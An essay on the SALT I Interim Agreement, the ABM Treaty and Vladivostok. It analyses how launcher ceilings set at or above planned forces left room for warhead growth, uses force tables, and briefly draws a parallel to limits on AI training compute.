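# Nuclear arms ceilings set at or above planned forces: SALT I, Vladivostok and the lessons for limits on AI

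## What the ceilings counted and what each side had by 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over their long-range nuclear weapons. They ran in two rounds from November 1969 to June 1979 and produced the two countries' first agreed limits on the missiles and bombers each could use to strike the other's homeland. Most of the limits were at or above what the two governments already had or had decided to build, and people have disagreed ever since about whether they restrained either side. A similar question would arise if governments limited the computing used to train an AI model but set the limit above the training runs that developers already plan.

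The United States proposed talks in December 1966. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, Soviet leaders equivocated until May 1968, when parity in numbers was in sight, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia that August then delayed the opening by more than a year. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the official American narrative, dates the first session to 17 November 1969, in Helsinki. On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers. The second round opened that November in Geneva. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and in June 1979 President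 Carter and Brezhnev signed the resulting SALT II treaty. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments broadly kept to its terms until 1986.

### The weapons and the unit of account

A launcher is the device that fires one missile. For an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which is fired from land, the launcher is usually a silo, a reinforced shaft in the ground. For a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), it is one of the submarine's tubes. ICBMs have a range of about 3,000 to 8,000 nautical miles, according to *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, a set of tables by Norris, Arkin and Cochran for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The third kind of weapon is the heavy bomber, an aircraft that can fly intercontinental missions.

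The 1972 freeze covered only missile launchers and, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes, left out bombers. The Vladivostok ceiling counted each ICBM launcher, SLBM launcher and heavy bomber as one "strategic delivery vehicle". It was an aggregate ceiling, meaning that it limited only the total and each side could choose its own mix.

Under this way of counting, each bomber would have counted as one, however many weapons it carried. Norris and colleagues estimate that at the end of 1972, 457 American bombers carried 3,573 bombs and short-range missiles, or about eight each, while 157 Soviet bombers carried 568, fewer than four each.

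Missiles differed just as much in how many warheads they carried. A warhead is one nuclear explosive that can be delivered to a target. Early missiles carried one each, and later ones could carry several. In the simpler design, the multiple re-entry vehicle, the warheads fall in a cluster around a single target. With multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, each warhead can be sent to its own target. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists the American Minuteman III, a land-based missile, with up to three MIRV warheads and the submarine-based Poseidon with up to ten. Replacing a single-warhead missile with one of these did not change the launcher count.

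A missile's throw weight, the weight it can send towards its targets, limits how many warheads it can carry and how large they can be. Soviet missiles generally had far more throw weight than American ones. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's own history, describes the resulting worry in Washington that a couple of hundred large Soviet missiles, once they had MIRVs and good guidance, might destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In 1972 they had neither, so throw weight mattered mainly as a measure of what a launcher could later become, and that was awkward to include in an agreement about present numbers.

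The two governments also disagreed about which weapons the talks should cover. Soviet negotiators wanted to call "strategic" any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That definition would have included America's forward-based systems, chiefly the shorter-range bombers on aircraft carriers and at bases in Europe, but excluded the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. American negotiators replied that the talks concerned intercontinental weapons, and that the forward-based aircraft were there to offset those Soviet missiles. The Soviet side gave way for the 1972 agreement, but American officials expected it to raise the matter again in the second round.

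### Why negotiators counted launchers

The agreements of 1972 had to work without inspectors on the ground. Each government would check on the other with its own equipment, mainly satellite photography, which the agreements called "national technical means of verification". CIA's *Strategic Arms Limitation Intel*, which predates the agreements, explains that the phrase was deliberately vague. Soviet officials would accept satellite observation in practice but would not sign anything that looked like an infringement of their territory, and the phrase let both sides know what they meant without saying it. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

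Analysts can count missile silos with some assurance from repeated satellite photographs, because a silo takes a lot of digging and then stays where it is. Missile submarines move, but they are built slowly in shipyards, where satellites can photograph them. As early as 1965, some American arms control officials were arguing that a treaty could limit the numbers and kinds of launchers and that the United States could check compliance well enough, according to a study from the files of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites. By the late 1960s, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, intelligence reports gave Soviet weapon numbers with high confidence, and officials' own confidence seems to have come from those reports.

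Nobody could photograph the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Norris and Cochran say that neither they nor American intelligence knew exactly how many warheads the Soviet MIRVed missiles carried. They therefore assumed that each missile carried as many as it could, or as many as a treaty's counting rule ascribed to it, though they thought it unlikely that every missile did. Flight tests are only a limited guide to the number deployed. The United States tested Poseidon with as many as 14 re-entry vehicles, deployed it with ten at most, and for some years probably loaded about nine on average, so an observer relying on the tests could have overestimated the average load by about half.

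Launcher counts also leave out spare missiles, though this is a smaller gap. The Pentagon believed in the 1980s that the Soviet Union kept extra missiles and could reload some of its silos. Norris and colleagues doubted that anyone would manage to reload during a nuclear war, so in this respect the negotiators' choice to count launchers looks reasonable.

A second NRO study describes the more serious drawback of the choice. According to the study, a limit on launcher numbers is easier to monitor than a limit on warhead type, but the features that the 1972 agreements protected from concealment made up a declining share of those that affected strategic stability. Accuracy and warhead numbers were becoming more important, and satellites could observe neither well.

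### The two build-ups

The United States built up its forces before the Soviet Union did and stopped sooner. In 1960 it had 1,515 bombers but few long-range missiles (12 ICBMs and 32 SLBMs). By April 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in service, which with 54 older and larger Titan IIs made 1,054 ICBMs. The Navy had 41 submarines with 16 tubes each, or 656 SLBM launchers. The number of missile launchers then stayed the same, while the bomber fleet shrank as old aircraft retired, so the American total peaked for the decade in 1967 and then drifted down. Instead of adding launchers, the United States spent money on better missiles for the same silos and tubes, and above all on MIRVs.

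The Soviet Union started late. The Department of Defense history traces its programme to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a United States with far superior forces compelled it to back down. Norris and colleagues give the following numbers of launchers and bombers for the end of each year:

| End of year | US ICBMs | US SLBMs | US bombers | US total | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet SLBMs | Soviet bombers | Soviet total |
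|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 203 | 144 | 1,306 | 1,653 | 30 | 72 | 133 | 235 |
| 1964 | 907 | 320 | 785 | 2,012 | 180 | 72 | 173 | 425 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 560 | 575 | 2,139 | 333 | 78 | 159 | 570 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 656 | 558 | 2,268 | 701 | 87 | 159 | 947 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 656 | 481 | 2,191 | 909 | 138 | 159 | 1,206 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 656 | 399 | 2,109 | 1,053 | 221 | 157 | 1,431 |
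| 1970 | 1,054 | 656 | 390 | 2,100 | 1,361 | 317 | 157 | 1,835 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 457 | 2,167 | 1,547 | 503 | 157 | 2,207 |

At the end of 1969, six weeks after the talks began, the American and Soviet ICBM forces happened to be one launcher apart. Three years later the Soviet force was one and a half times the size of the American one.

The Soviet columns are estimates. The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, so Norris and colleagues worked mostly from what American agencies released. The sources agree fairly well on ICBMs but less well on submarines. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) describes a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that put the Soviet force at 900 ICBM launchers in 1968, against 909 in the table. In the official narrative, Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled during the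 first round of talks, but in the table they rose from 221 at the end of 1969 to 503 at the end of 1972, a little more than double.

The figures for American bombers are the least settled in the table, although nobody was hiding them. The Nixon Foundation cites a State Department figure of 576 for 1969, while the table gives 399. The table counts aircraft assigned to operational units but not those in storage, which probably explains most of the difference. It also includes the FB-111A, a medium bomber that, according to Norris and Cochran, the SALT treaties did not count. Comparing a force with a ceiling therefore requires checking which bombers the total includes.

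Launchers still under construction raise a similar difficulty. When the two leaders signed the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 ICBM launchers, including those under construction. The protocol in *1972 SALT I* (1972) sets the corresponding Soviet baseline for submarines at 740 launchers. With the 157 bombers, the Soviet total was 2,515, close to the 2,500 that officials in Washington were using that autumn for the current Soviet level. They put the American level at 2,200, and the United States had no silos under construction. The gap between the two forces was therefore about 40 if one counts only finished weapons, or about 350 with unfinished ones included.

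By 1972, officials spoke of parity. The Department of Defense history uses the word to mean that each side could absorb a devastating first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This does not require equal numbers. In 1972 the Soviet Union led in ICBMs and throw weight, and the United States led in bombers, warheads and accuracy.

### Three yardsticks and the meaning of slack

Whether a ceiling is high or low depends on the comparison, and people arguing about SALT have compared its ceilings with three different things, often without saying which. The present force is what a state has on the day it signs. The planned force is what the state intends to have at a stated later date, after retirements as well as additions. The unconstrained projection is an estimate of what the state would build by that date without an agreement. It can exceed the plan because governments revise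 their plans, particularly when a rival is building too.

Slack is the ceiling minus the planned force:

slack = ceiling − planned force

If slack is positive, the state can carry out its whole programme with room to spare. The ceiling binds if slack is zero or negative. At zero, the state can finish its programme but add nothing, and below zero it must give something up.

An invented state has 1,000 launchers today and plans to have 1,300 in ten years. Analysts in a rival state believe it would reach 1,700 without an agreement. The two states now agree on a ceiling of 1,400 each. The ceiling allows the first state 400 more launchers than it has today, an increase of 40 per cent. It is also a cut of 300 from the analysts' projection. It leaves slack of 100 above the state's plan, so the agreement changes nothing unless the plan grows. A critic, a supporter and a budget official could each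 correctly cite a different one of these figures. If the rival planned to have 1,500 launchers, its slack is −100 and the ceiling binds.

Some of the three yardsticks are easier to check than others. Satellites can establish the present force, with some uncertainty about unfinished silos. A government knows its own plan but has to guess at the other side's. The unconstrained projection can't be checked against events once an agreement exists, because it describes what would have happened without one. I would trust a claim that a ceiling "cut" future forces only as far as I trust the projection behind it, and the people who made such projections usually had a view on whether the agreement was good.

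Slack is measured in the same unit as the ceiling. Suppose the invented state keeps to its plan of 1,300 launchers but fits each one with a three-warhead missile instead of a single-warhead one. It then has 3,900 warheads instead of 1,300, but its slack under the launcher ceiling is still 100.

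## The 1972 freeze and the programmes it left alone

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 has eight short articles, a Protocol with the submarine numbers, and a set of statements recording what the negotiators had and had not agreed. Each side could finish the missile launchers it had already started and later replace old launchers with new ones, but it could not add to the total. How much this constrained either government depends on what it would otherwise have built, and Washington could only guess at Soviet plans.

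### The terms, article by article

In Article I, the two governments promised not to start building any more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. A separate agreed statement let them complete those under construction on the day of signature. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as reproduced with its attachments by the Federation of American Scientists, gives no ICBM number for either side. The familiar totals of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers are American counts.

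The freeze covered only "fixed" ICBM launchers, so it did not limit mobile ones. The American delegation had wanted to ban mobile ICBM launchers, which neither side had yet deployed, but dropped the demand six days before the signing. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, instead put on record that the United States would consider such a deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. A unilateral statement like this does not bind the other side, but it gives a government grounds to complain later.

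Article II barred each side from turning a silo for a light ICBM, or one that dated from before 1964, into a silo for a modern heavy ICBM. In practice this capped the SS-9, the large Soviet missile that most worried the Pentagon, at 313. But the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. According to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a briefing for Nixon from May 1972, the SS-9 had a volume of about 220 cubic metres and the lighter SS-11 about 67. American negotiators proposed to draw the line at the SS-11 or at 70 cubic metres. The Soviet delegation refused, so on the last day Smith could only announce that the United States would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest light one then in service.

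A limit on silo size partly substituted for a limit on missile size. Both sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos "significantly", and defined that as by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The wording does not settle whether depth and width could both grow. If they could, a silo 15 per cent larger in each dimension would have about one and a half times the volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52), enough for a "light" missile much bigger than the SS-11. The agreement therefore capped SS-9s firmly but left the Soviet Union considerable freedom to build missiles somewhat smaller than the SS-9.

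Article III limited submarines to those in service or under construction at signature, plus replacements, and the Protocol set the numbers. Article IV allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles and launchers, which covered the main American programme of the time, fitting MIRVs to existing missiles.

The remaining articles were about running the agreement. In Article V both sides promised not to hide things from satellites, but neither had to change its current construction practices. The Soviet Union could go on building submarines inside covered halls, where satellites could not count a boat's launch tubes. Under Article VI, questions about compliance went to a joint commission, and in Article VII the two governments agreed to keep negotiating. The agreement was to last five years from its entry into force on 3 October 1972, and either side could leave on six months' notice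 if extraordinary events jeopardized its "supreme interests".

### How old missiles became new submarines

The Protocol gave each side a baseline and a maximum for missile launchers on submarines. The United States had a baseline of 656 launchers, the number on its 41 existing boats, and a maximum of 710 on 44 boats. The Soviet Union had a baseline of 740 and a maximum of 950 on 62 modern boats. To go above its baseline, a government had to retire one older launcher for each new one, either an ICBM launcher of a pre-1964 type or a launcher on an older submarine.

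For the United States the older launchers were the 54 Titan IIs, and 656 plus 54 is 710. The Soviet equivalents were two early ICBMs, the SS-7 and SS-8. Intelligence in the spring of 1972 put these at 134 on open pads and 75 in silos, or 209 altogether, which is one short of the difference between 740 and 950. If each side had retired all its old ICBMs in exchange for submarine launchers, the totals would have looked like this:

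| Launchers | US baseline | US after full exchange | Soviet baseline | Soviet after full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | 1,054 | 1,000 | 1,618 | 1,408 |
| SLBM | 656 | 710 | 740 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,358 |

A 1973 paper for NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gives the same American total and a Soviet total of 2,359. The extra launcher probably comes from retiring 209 old missiles in exchange for 210 new places.

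Under the Protocol, the Soviet Union could keep all its old missiles if it stopped at 740 submarine launchers, and had to dismantle them only if it wanted to build up to 950. Kissinger later described this exchange as a Soviet sacrifice. In his memoirs, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, he wrote that the Soviets were forced to scrap about 210 of their older ICBMs to get under the limit. The Protocol did not force them to, and a government that wanted modern submarines more than ten-year-old missiles on open pads would have given up the missiles readily. The exchange kept the total constant and would remove some large missiles that the White House thought most useful for a first strike, but it was mainly a way of letting a new programme go ahead within a fixed total.

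### Where the Soviet baseline came from

The figure of 740 was supposed to be the number of launchers the Soviet navy already had in service or under construction. The two sides settled it in Moscow on 25 May, the day before the signing, when Kissinger argued at length with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* records the argument in detail.

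Kissinger explained how the American side had arrived at 62 boats. It believed that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern Y-class submarines, plus about 100 launchers on older G-class and H-class boats. Replacing those launchers with new ones on modern boats would bring the modern fleet to 48, and replacing the old SS-7 and SS-8 ICBMs with submarine-launched missiles would bring it to 62. The launcher figures of 740 and 950 seem to have been calculated the same way. Subtracting the 100 old launchers from 740 leaves 640 modern ones, enough for 40 boats with 16 tubes each, and adding 210 to the 740 for the old ICBMs gives 950.

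Smirnov wanted to start from 48 modern boats, or 768 launchers. Kissinger didn't believe that the Soviet Union had that many. Four days earlier, he had told Smith to insist on a base of about 41 to 43, "which corresponds to real situation" (Kissinger 1972, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). The National Security Council staff suspected that Moscow was padding its starting figure to compensate for British and French submarines. The Soviet delegation openly claimed such compensation in a unilateral statement, in which it counted 50 boats and 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together and reserved the right to build more if the allies did. Smith rejected the reasoning twice.

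Smirnov then accepted 740 and agreed that it would include the nuclear-powered H-class boats. He and Gromyko would not include the diesel-powered G class, which carried three missiles per boat. Gromyko called such submarines toys. Kissinger said 70 launchers were at stake, and a message in the Office of the Historian's records lists these as 60 old launchers on 20 diesel boats and 10 modern ones on two test boats. Late that night, Kissinger proposed as a compromise that the G class stay outside the 740 but that any modern missile on any submarine count against the 950. The rule went into the Protocol almost as he proposed it.

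This resolved the fear that the Soviet navy would put modern missiles on its diesel boats. It also made the baseline more generous. Kissinger had removed 70 launchers from the category without lowering the baseline to match, so the Soviet Union could now finish about 70 more modern launchers before it had to retire anything.

How far 740 exceeded the real force depends on which American count one uses. That spring, *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council* had warned Kissinger that the existing estimates were "significantly inflated". Analysts had noticed Soviet yards launching Y-class boats in an odd order and concluded that construction was speeding up, but new photographs showed that the yards had slowed down to make extensive design changes. The memorandum cut the expected number of modern boats from 43–45 to 41. It also cut the expected number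 of launchers from 690–720 to about 604, partly because many of the newer boats would carry 12 large missiles instead of 16 smaller ones.

A third figure comes from the National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, a secret White House document of May 1972 that prepared officials to defend the agreements. According to the notes, the Soviet Union had about as many boats and missiles in service or under construction as the United States, which would mean about 41 boats and 656 missiles. Comparing the missile figure with 740 requires adding the H-class launchers, which numbered about 30 if the G class had 70 of the 100.

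| American count, spring 1972 | Modern Soviet launchers | With the H class | How far 740 exceeded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, by then superseded | 690–720 | 720–750 | −10 to 20 |
| White House briefing notes | about 656 | about 686 | about 54 |
| Odeen and Sonnenfeldt's correction | about 604 | about 634 | about 106 |

So 740 was about right by an estimate that Kissinger's staff had already abandoned, and about a sixth too high by the one they preferred. The preferred estimate was uncertain because the analysts did not know whether four of the boats in the construction halls would have 12 tubes or 16, but this could change the total by no more than 16 launchers.

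The Soviet negotiators may have had the inflated figures in mind when they asked for 48. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt complained that Smith had mentioned the American estimates to his Soviet counterpart and that officials had leaked them to the press. The timing rules were also generous. According to *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis (Tucker)*, Nixon had agreed to let the cut-off date for submarines slip to the date of signature. Any boat a Soviet yard started before then would count as part of the existing force.

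### The American right to 710

The Protocol also allowed the United States 54 more submarine launchers and three more missile submarines, but the country could hardly have used them before the agreement expired in October 1977. The next American missile submarine was the Undersea Long-range Missile System (ULMS), later renamed Trident. According to the briefing notes, White House staff expected it in the 1980s, or in 1978 or 1979 with maximum acceleration. The Pentagon's cheaper alternative was an improved version of its existing 640-class boat. Kissinger, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, gives 1977 as the date for that boat to enter service, so even this would have arrived at the very end of the term.

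Some evidence also suggests that the White House privately promised not to build the extra boats. On 25 May Smirnov summed up the deal as 41 American submarines "plus three according to the letter—plus three you would not use". Kissinger did not contradict him, although the record shows that a chime then rang and Kissinger said he had to go. Nixon's briefing paper, which is consistent with Smirnov's version, describes the United States as limited to its current 41 submarines, in line with a proposal Brezhnev had made in April. Nixon put a question mark beside that sentence.

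Kissinger probably gave some kind of assurance. Its form is less clear, because "the letter" could mean a written promise or just the exact wording of the Protocol. Either way, he would have conceded very little, because he would have been giving up boats that the Navy could not deliver in time.

Kissinger did protect the freedom to start building for the years after 1977. He told Smith on 21 May that the United States had to be able to lay keels for ULMS without destroying its Polaris submarines. The final text allowed this, because an agreed statement did not require a government to begin dismantling an old launcher until the replacement submarine began its sea trials, and by then the Interim Agreement would probably have lapsed.

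### What the White House thought the freeze constrained

The briefing notes describe the American position more frankly than the agreement's public defenders usually did. The drafter expected critics to object that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority in missile numbers, and advised officials to compare it with what would happen without an agreement instead of with an ideal one. He argued that the United States came out well on that comparison, because the agreement interrupted Soviet momentum and "does not affect the things we are doing", meaning MIRVs, or what the United States could do next, meaning ULMS.

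According to the notes, the United States did not intend to build more land-based missiles and, apart from MIRVs for the Poseidon missile, had no active submarine missile programme when the talks began. It could not compete with the Soviet Union in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978. The programmes that mattered could continue. A new ULMS missile with a range of 4,000 nautical miles would let American submarines operate in about 35 million square miles of ocean, up from four million. The agreement did not cover bombers. Development of the B-1 would continue, and the Air Force would equip about 280 of its B-52s to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each.

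The drafter also pointed out that these programmes would begin to mature at about the time the agreement came up for review. The freeze would hold Soviet numbers down while the United States had nothing to add, and would run out just as new American weapons started to become available. This looks like good bargaining by the United States, but it also means that the agreement required the United States to give up almost nothing. Kissinger acknowledged this in his memoirs, writing that "for us the sacrifice was theoretical."

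Officials preparing to face a sceptical Congress had good reason to stress how free the United States remained, and the same document asks Congress to support the continuing weapons programmes. The claim is still accurate, because the American ceiling of 1,710 missile launchers matched both the planned force and the number in service since 1967. The ceiling was strictly binding, since it left no room to add launchers, but it did not require the United States to cancel or shrink any programme.

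### How solid was the Soviet projection?

The best argument for the freeze in the notes concerned submarines. According to the drafter, Soviet yards were producing eight or nine boats a year, and in five years the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles. If the projection was right, the ceiling was 18 to 23 submarines below what the Soviet Union would otherwise have had.

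The projection can be reconstructed by adding five years at eight or nine boats a year to the 41 already in hand, which gives 81 to 86. It therefore depends on the building rate, and there are reasons to think that the assumed rate was too high. The estimates by Norris, Arkin and Cochran in the previous section put the Soviet force at 317 submarine launchers at the end of 1970 and 503 at the end of 1972, an increase of 93 a year, or about six boats with 16 tubes each. This is only a rough check, because finished launchers lag behind work in the yards. But Odeen and Sonnenfeldt had also found that the yards were slowing down, and that analysts had mistaken the slowdown for an acceleration.

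One can also ask how fast the Soviet Union had to build for the limit on boats to matter. Going from 41 to 62 in five years takes 21 boats, or slightly more than four a year:

| Boats started each year | Fleet after five years | Boats prevented by a limit of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 0 |
| 6 | 71 | 9 |
| 8 | 81 | 19 |
| 9 | 86 | 24 |

The limit on launchers was looser. If all the new boats carried 12 missiles, building six a year would add 360 launchers over five years to the existing 604, for a total of 964, barely above the limit of 950.

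The slowdown doesn't show that the Soviet programme was ending, because the yards were changing over to a longer boat with larger missiles and had 12 boats in the construction halls. Soviet statements in the talks also suggest that the limit was unwelcome. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger in April that Moscow thought it would be very difficult to include submarines. On 25 May Smirnov said that his navy considered the Soviet figures extremely small. Negotiators make such claims whether or not they are true, so these deserve only a little weight.

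Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, is less favourable to the bargain, describing Kissinger as using his private channel to Dobrynin to authorize the 62-boat fleet "that Moscow wanted in the first place". If Moscow had planned on 62, the limit on boats prevented none. In Kissinger's account, American officials built the number up from existing launchers, which suggests that it was not Moscow's plan, though he was hardly a neutral witness. The agreement seems likely to have prevented some submarines, perhaps around ten. The figure of about twenty assumes a building rate that the available evidence does not support.

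The case for the ICBM freeze is weaker. By the same Norris, Arkin and Cochran estimates, the Soviet Union added 308 ICBM launchers in 1970 but only 186 in the next two years together. An undated press commentary in CIA files described the momentum in Soviet ICBM numbers as "petering out" and suggested that the main missile programmes might be over. It noted a sharper slowdown in the SS-9. In August 1969 the Soviet Union had more than 275 SS-9s in service or under construction, and Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, predicted an increase of 50 or more a year. At that rate there would have been over 400 by the time of the Moscow summit, but there were 313.

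The White House drafter conceded, "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers", but added that for five years they now could not do so without breaking the agreement. That is a fair account of what the ICBM freeze achieved. It insured the United States against a new round of silo building, and against more SS-9s in particular. This had some value even if the Soviets had no such plans, but less than stopping a build-up in progress would have had.

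### The defences that the ABM Treaty did cut

The ABM Treaty, which the two leaders signed alongside the Interim Agreement, did set a ceiling far below what the United States had announced. In 1969 the Nixon administration had proposed Safeguard, a system with 12 sites across the country. The treaty allowed each side two sites, one to protect the capital and one to protect an ICBM field, with 100 interceptor missiles at each.

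The treaty also prohibited any deployment that would defend substantially the whole of a country, according to the State Department's analysis. It banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space, and restricted large radars, which take years to build and could have been the first step towards a wider system. Unlike the Interim Agreement, it had no expiry date. But Smith warned that if the two sides failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to withdraw.

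The treaty ended American work that was under way. Congress had begun to fund two Safeguard sites to defend Minuteman missiles, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana. The treaty let the United States keep only one, and it kept Grand Forks. Kissinger had listed the end of work at Malmstrom among the drawbacks of the deal.

The treaty cut ten of the 12 sites planned in 1969, but it cut fewer from what the United States would probably have built. Safeguard survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Agnew broke a tie. According to the briefing notes, the administration could not later get the full system through Congress "under any circumstances". Even the four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. Burr found that Kissinger privately acknowledged he had "no military rationale" for the sites his government was proposing to defend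 ICBMs.

By August 1970, CIA analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognized that a determined attacker could overwhelm or exhaust the system. The White House drafter still argued that without a treaty the Soviet Union could have deployed a comprehensive defence. Both governments were losing faith in missile defence before they limited it, which must have made a low ceiling much easier to accept.

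Kissinger also argued that the ABM Treaty would reduce the incentive to add offensive missiles. He told members of Congress in June 1972 that if either side built a nationwide defence, the other would want more missiles to get through it. This argument is sound, and it is a reason to credit the treaty more than the Interim Agreement with restraining the competition, although the treaty removed only one of the reasons governments had for building missiles.

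In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that lowered the defensive limit further, to one site each. Congress had refused to pay for a site at Washington, and the Soviet Union had no interest in building one to protect its missiles. The Soviet Union kept its existing system around Moscow. Congress closed the Grand Forks site in 1975–76, which left the United States with no sites, though it was allowed one.

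## Warhead growth under the launcher freeze

The United States had 1,710 long-range missile launchers when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in 1972, and still had 1,710 when the agreement expired in October 1977. According to Norris and colleagues, the number of warheads on those missiles rose from about 4,000 at the end of 1972 to about 7,000 at the end of 1977. The Soviet increase came later but was faster. These increases did not violate the agreement, which let both sides modernize their missiles.

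### How the United States added warheads

The Air Force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each. It replaced 550 of them with the Minuteman III, which carried three MIRV warheads, and left one warhead on each of the others:

550 × 3 + 450 × 1 = 2,100

The first Minuteman IIIs went on alert in August 1970, and the Air Force had all 550 by July 1975. Norris and colleagues' total of 2,144 warheads for the whole ICBM force includes the 54 Titan IIs. It leaves out ten Minutemen that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast launch orders during a war.

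The Navy put Poseidon missiles in 496 of its 656 submarine tubes, and the other 160 held older Polaris missiles. Counting ten warheads on each Poseidon (4,960 in all) and one on each Polaris gives 5,120, the Norris figure for 1978. If Poseidon carried nine on average, as it probably did for some years, the true number was about 500 lower.

Less than half of this programme was complete when the freeze began. The Norris totals imply that about 300 Minuteman IIIs and 192 Poseidons were in place at the end of 1972, out of an eventual 1,046 missiles. The United States deployed almost all the rest during the agreement's five-year term.

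The United States could also have deployed more warheads than it planned. According to the White House briefing notes of May 1972, it could add nearly 1,000 by fitting MIRVs to the rest of the Minuteman force, and another 1,500 to 2,000 on submarines if the Navy accepted a shorter range. Together these options would have added 2,500 to 3,000 warheads, even though the United States had no slack under the launcher ceiling.

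### The Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), which draws on American archives. Deployment began about four years after the first Minuteman III entered service. Norris and colleagues first count the extra warheads at the end of 1975, so few were probably in service before then.

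The Soviet Union deployed the warheads on three new ICBMs. The SS-18 replaced the SS-9 as the heavy missile, and the SS-17 and SS-19 replaced many of the lighter SS-11s. The throw weights below are those the United States and the Soviet Union declared for the 1991 START treaty.

| Missile | Throw weight | MIRV warheads, at most | Missiles in 1984 | Warheads in 1984, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
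| SS-17 | 2,550 kg | 4 | 150 | 600 |
| SS-18 | 8,800 kg | 10 | 308 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 | 4,350 kg | 6 | 360 | 2,160 |
| Minuteman III | 1,150 kg | 3 | 550 | 1,650 |

Another 580 Soviet ICBMs had one warhead each, which brings the Soviet total to the 6,420 that Norris and colleagues give. The total had been 1,587 ten years earlier, and the number of Soviet ICBM launchers had since fallen from 1,587 to 1,398. The SS-19 had nearly four times the throw weight of a Minuteman III but counted as a light missile, because the two sides had failed in 1972 to agree on what "heavy" meant.

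Some American intelligence projections had been much higher. Kieninger mentions one of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number Norris and colleagues count. SALT II's limits, rather than bad forecasting, may explain part of the gap.

The full series, for the end of each year, includes bombers and their weapons:

| Year | US launchers and bombers | US warheads | Soviet launchers and bombers | Soviet warheads |
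|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,100 | 4,960 | 1,835 | 2,216 |
| 1971 | 2,087 | 6,064 | 2,075 | 2,441 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,601 | 2,207 | 2,573 |
| 1973 | 2,133 | 8,885 | 2,339 | 2,711 |
| 1974 | 2,106 | 9,324 | 2,423 | 2,795 |
| 1975 | 2,106 | 9,828 | 2,515 | 3,217 |
| 1976 | 2,092 | 10,436 | 2,545 | 3,477 |
| 1977 | 2,092 | 10,580 | 2,562 | 4,242 |
| 1978 | 2,086 | 10,832 | 2,557 | 5,516 |
| 1979 | 2,086 | 10,800 | 2,548 | 6,571 |
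| 1980 | 2,022 | 10,608 | 2,545 | 7,480 |
| 1981 | 1,966 | 10,688 | 2,593 | 8,296 |
| 1982 | 1,921 | 10,515 | 2,545 | 8,904 |
| 1983 | 1,905 | 10,802 | 2,543 | 9,300 |
| 1984 | 1,943 | 11,500 | 2,540 | 9,626 |
| 1985 | 1,965 | 11,974 | 2,538 | 10,012 |

Over the 15 years, the American launcher total fell by 6 per cent while warheads rose to 2.4 times their earlier number. Missiles account for about 85 per cent of that increase and bombers for the rest. The Soviet launcher total rose by 38 per cent, nearly all of it before 1976, and warheads rose to 4.5 times their earlier number.

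The Pentagon published lower figures, partly because it assumed fewer weapons per bomber. For 1 January 1981 it gave 9,000 American and 7,000 Soviet warheads, against 10,608 and 7,480 in the table. But its figures for both countries also more than doubled over the 1970s, so the choice of dataset matters little here.

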